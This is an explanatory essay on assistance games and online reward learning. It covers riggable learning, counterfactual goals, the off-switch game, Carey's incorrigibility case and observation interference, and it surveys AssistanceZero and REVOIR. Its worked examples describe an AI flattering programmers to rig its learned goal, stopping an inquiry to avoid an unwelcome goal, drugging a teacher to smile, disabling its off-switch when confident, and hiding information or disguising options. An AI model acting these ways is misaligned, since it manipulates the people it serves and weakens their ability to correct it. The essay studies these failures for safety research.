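Suppose the next release is worth 10 points if it delivers what the programmers want and 0 if it doesn't. An AI that has to guess averages 5 points. An AI that hears the programmers' honest reaction first averages 8.5, so the reaction is worth 3.5 points to it.

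If the AI flatters the programmers before asking, they might praise the release 95% of the time whichever goal they have. The two probabilities in the formula would then be equal, and the result would stay at 0.5. The AI would have to guess again, and would lose 3.5 points. A satisfaction maximiser would still flatter them, because flattery raises the chance of praise from 55% to 95%.

This works only if the AI recognises that flattery has made the praise uninformative. If it takes all praise as honest, one round will make it 82% sure that the programmers want speed. If they actually want reliability, it will start building the wrong program. After three rounds, which it treats as independent evidence, it will be 99% sure that they want speed.

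The AI may even have a reason to mislead itself. Suppose it correctly predicts that flattery brings praise 95% of the time, but its rule for learning the goal still counts all praise as honest. Designers could easily cause this by writing the learning rule by hand and training the predictions separately. If the AI asks honestly, its estimate of "speed" will be 0.5 on average. If it flatters first, the average will be

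$$0.95 \times 0.82 + 0.05 \times 0.11 \approx 0.78$$

Suppose the AI finds a fast program much easier to write than a reliable one. If it judges its success by whichever goal it ends up with, it will flatter the programmers to get speed as its goal.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define this fault precisely. Let $h_n$ be the complete record of what an AI has done and observed over *n* steps. A learning process ρ assigns a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ to each reward function *R* that might be the right one. Averaging the reward functions with these probabilities gives

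$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R$$

The process is *unriggable* if the AI cannot shift this average by choosing how to behave. Formally, for every partial record $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\; e_\rho(h_n)$$

must be the same for every policy π, where ξ stands for the AI's prior beliefs about its environment. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. The flattering AI's process is riggable because flattery moves its average estimate from 0.5 to 0.78.

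A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on facts about the environment μ, which the AI can discover but not alter. There must be a rule η that gives the probability of each goal in each environment, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\; P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The AI's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but they don't affect η. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average.

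In the main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer. Banking is easier and gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the mother is certain to answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by picking which parent to ask.

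If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But the process is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career has to be banking if the child asks the mother and medicine if the child asks the father, and no rule η can give both results.

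Being unriggable is therefore not enough to prevent manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an AI plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the AI can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a White win or a Black win, so the process is unriggable. But the AI makes the swap, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

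A riggable process can also make an AI do something that is worse under every goal it might have. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because banking then earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, while medicine earns only 1. But a child already set on either career would have done better by asking the father.

### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an AI to maximise whatever goal is in an envelope in an hour. The AI can write an easy goal and put it in the envelope. If the instruction refers instead to the goal that would have been there had nobody switched the AI on, the AI can still put in its own note, but it learns nothing from that note about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

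In general, the designers pick a fixed, harmless policy $\pi_0$. The AI's goal is then the one it would have learned by following $\pi_0$, whatever it does in fact:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\; P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The researchers tested this on a small grid, using Q-learning. An agent could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The ordinary learner gave each career a weight of one half until it asked a parent, then took its goal from the first parent it asked. The counterfactual learner used the answer it would have got if it had gone straight to the mother. The researchers counted that answer as correct.

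| The parents' answers | What the ordinary learner did | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walked to the mother for an answer it could predict, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
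| Always the same, each answer equally likely | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would have answered "doctor", the ordinary learner could predict this. It stayed away from them because the money still counted for half its value as long as it didn't ask. An AI with this fault might avoid a meeting where the programmers were going to ask for something difficult.

A harmless policy $\pi_0$ is easy to define on a grid, but harder to define when the AI works for programmers. If the AI does nothing under $\pi_0$, the programmers never see a new release, and may never say whether they would give up some reliability for speed. If it asks them one neutral question, their answer may depend on the wording. The AI also has to predict an answer that nobody ever gives, so nobody can check its prediction. And if the programmers realise from the real release that they asked for the wrong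 thing, the AI may ignore them, because under $\pi_0$ they would never have found out.

*Optimisation in manipulating humans* accepts that it is unclear how to define counterfactual preferences, and instead considers a test for manipulation. If designers slightly rescale the AI's score for each goal, a manipulative AI will push people towards a different goal, whereas an honest learner will find the same preferences as before. The test fails if the AI makes people agree to anything it suggests, because such people are useful to it under any scoring.

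Some sensible-looking rules for learning a goal also let an AI avoid learning one it doesn't want. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces Armstrong and colleagues' paper, describes an AI that can question two guards, one truthful and one a liar. Once it is certain which guard is truthful, it must adopt that guard's answer as its goal. If the AI expects an unwelcome answer, it can stop investigating just before it becomes certain. An AI that accepts the programmers' wishes only when it is sure they are sincere could similarly avoid becoming sure.

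A reader of the post raised a more basic objection. If the designers decide in advance that the goal is to make the human teacher smile as much as possible, nothing the AI does can change this goal, so the learning process is unriggable. But the AI still has a reason to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The same problem arises with a fixed goal of satisfying programmers. Uninfluenceable learning prevents the AI from influencing which goal it learns, but doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate people when that goal refers to their reactions.

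### Where the model of the programmers comes from

The figures of 0.9 and 0.2 in the Bayesian example were assumptions. The AI can count how often programmers praise a release, but not how often they do so when they want speed, because it never observes what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a machine learns from a single human action depends on the whole policy it assumes the human follows. Suppose these programmers are unusually polite and would praise the rushed release 80% of the time even if they wanted reliability. Their praise should then raise the probability that they want speed only to 0.53, but the AI, still assuming 0.2, raises it to 0.82.

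Russell acknowledges that people are inconsistent, weak-willed and limited in what they can work out, so their actions are an imperfect guide to their values. For example, someone who loses a chess game made losing moves while trying to win. He expects that machines will need much better models of human thinking to learn people's values from such behaviour.

The designers' model of the programmers also determines whether the AI accepts correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or let a human decide. If the plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 2 on average. Letting the human decide is worth 6 if the human allows good plans and stops bad ones, and still worth 4 if the human gets one decision in five wrong.

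But if the robot is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 and asking this fallible human only 7.5, so the robot goes ahead without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that a robot never disables its off-switch if the human is fully rational, but that if the human is less than fully rational, the robot will disable the switch if it is certain what the human wants.

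An AI may be right to overrule a mistaken programmer if it has good reasons for its confidence, but it may be confident for bad reasons. After three rounds of praise that it wrongly takes as honest, the AI in the Bayesian example puts the odds that the programmers want speed rather than reliability at 91 to 1. An honest reaction without praise is eight times as likely if they want reliability, so one such reaction cuts the odds to about 11 to 1. The AI is still 92% sure that they want speed, and it takes three such reactions before it considers reliability more likely.

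*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where a programming error has worse effects. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants, and a safe one is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, the AI's reward formula has a plus sign where it should have a minus, so the AI values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human recommends. In half of those cases, or 5% of all cases, the true result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

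Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty AI has no reason, given its beliefs, to obey it. If the designers program the AI to obey regardless of its beliefs, the human can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the AI can reach its goal by a route where the command doesn't work, it does. Carey concludes that the reassuring theorems about assistance games hold only if the AI's prior and reward formula are correct, but people want an off-switch mainly for cases where something is wrong.

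Carey's game assumes an error that no amount of feedback can correct. An AI that considered a broader range of hypotheses might discover that its formula was wrong, but no practical system can consider every hypothesis.

### Too many questions and too little information

An AI trying to learn what the programmers want may go too far. If an honest reaction is worth 3.5 points to it and a phone call at three in the morning loses it none, it will make the call. Interrogating people doesn't change what they want, so uninfluenceable learning doesn't rule it out. The designers have to make the reward lower when the AI burdens the programmers.

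The AI may also have a reason to hide information from people whose goals it shares. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither player sees everything. In its first example, though, the AI does better by revealing information. The AI installs a toolkit on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation has an even chance of working. A programmer then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the toolkit is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, the programmer does best not to run it, which is worth 0. If the AI turns logging on first, the programmer can check that the installation worked before running the experiment, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best AI therefore reveals its own failures, whereas RLHF rewarded hiding them in a similar example from Lang and colleagues.

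Emmons and colleagues then identify three reasons for an AI to interfere with what people see, by which they mean giving them less information when it could give them more without changing anything else:

- It may know something that it cannot easily say. If a programmer lists the available versions of the toolkit, and only the AI knows which ones will work with the other software, it can remove the unsuitable versions from the list.
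- It may want to learn a preference. An AI that needs to know whether a programmer prefers machines with graphics processors can disguise one of two ordinary machines as a graphics machine and see which the programmer picks.
- It may want to prevent mistakes. A programmer chooses between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary shows only which setting is better. On a standard model of human error, people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The programmer then gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

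Emmons and colleagues prove that if the AI and a fully rational person can exchange messages freely, the best AI need not interfere for either of the first two reasons. In practice, messages take time and people misunderstand them. The researchers don't call this interference deception, because a person who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate probabilities. A programmer who knows that the AI removes unsuitable versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. But a programmer who doesn't know about the disguised machine has a false belief, even though the AI is trying to help.

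They also simulated a choice among five products. If the AI knew nothing the person didn't, it had no reason to hide any of them. The more it knew, the more products the best policy hid. When the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five, so that the AI made the choice itself. An AI that underestimates its programmers might likewise hide options from them. The researchers have not tested these predictions on people. They suggest that future systems tell users when they are withholding something and let users override that decision.

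### Building such assistants

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the block-building game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

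A standard reinforcement-learning method produced assistants that did almost nothing, because most of their early guesses lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and used its predictions to search for helpful moves. This assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the number of actions a simulated person took from 200 to 158.

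The assistant's performance also depended on how the simulated person was modelled. The researchers compared eight models of human players, using recordings of five people. Models that only maximised points built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation of real players with some planning. An assistant trained with one of these saved the simulated person about 65 actions out of 245.

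Real players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that this assistant learned from corrections, removing the other misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two. The study did not include an assistant trained with RLHF. It also didn't test whether the assistant would manipulate players, since the assistant could do little except move around and place or break blocks, and its score came from the plan, not from the players' opinions.

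*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to language models. Its system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and estimates how likely each is. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question and calculates how much better it could act afterwards. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

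On simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could correct its answer afterwards. REVOIR looks only one question ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used language models to play the users, and real programmers may give answers that REVOIR's model of them would never predict.

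Computational limits can also constrain how well an assistant performs. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who work together repeatedly. They give efficient methods whose average result approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies could achieve. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case result, so particular tasks may be much easier.

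Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training coding assistants in the same way, with a set of tests as the goal. If the user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed, and it would gain nothing by fooling the user. But the Minecraft assistant could learn from the players' behaviour because the researchers had a plan of every house and could score the assistant's guesses against it. Nobody has such a plan of what programmers want, and the designers' tests would be only a partial substitute.
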